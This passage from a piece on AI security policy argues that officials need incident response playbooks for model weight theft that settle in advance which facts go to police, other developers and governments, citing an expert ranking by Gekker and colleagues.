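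Officials would have to agree on recipients before a breach, because they won't have time afterwards. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security and incident sharing sixth. A playbook for weight theft could set out which facts go to the police, which to other developers and which to every government. The official on duty would then only have to fill in the model's name and send each message.
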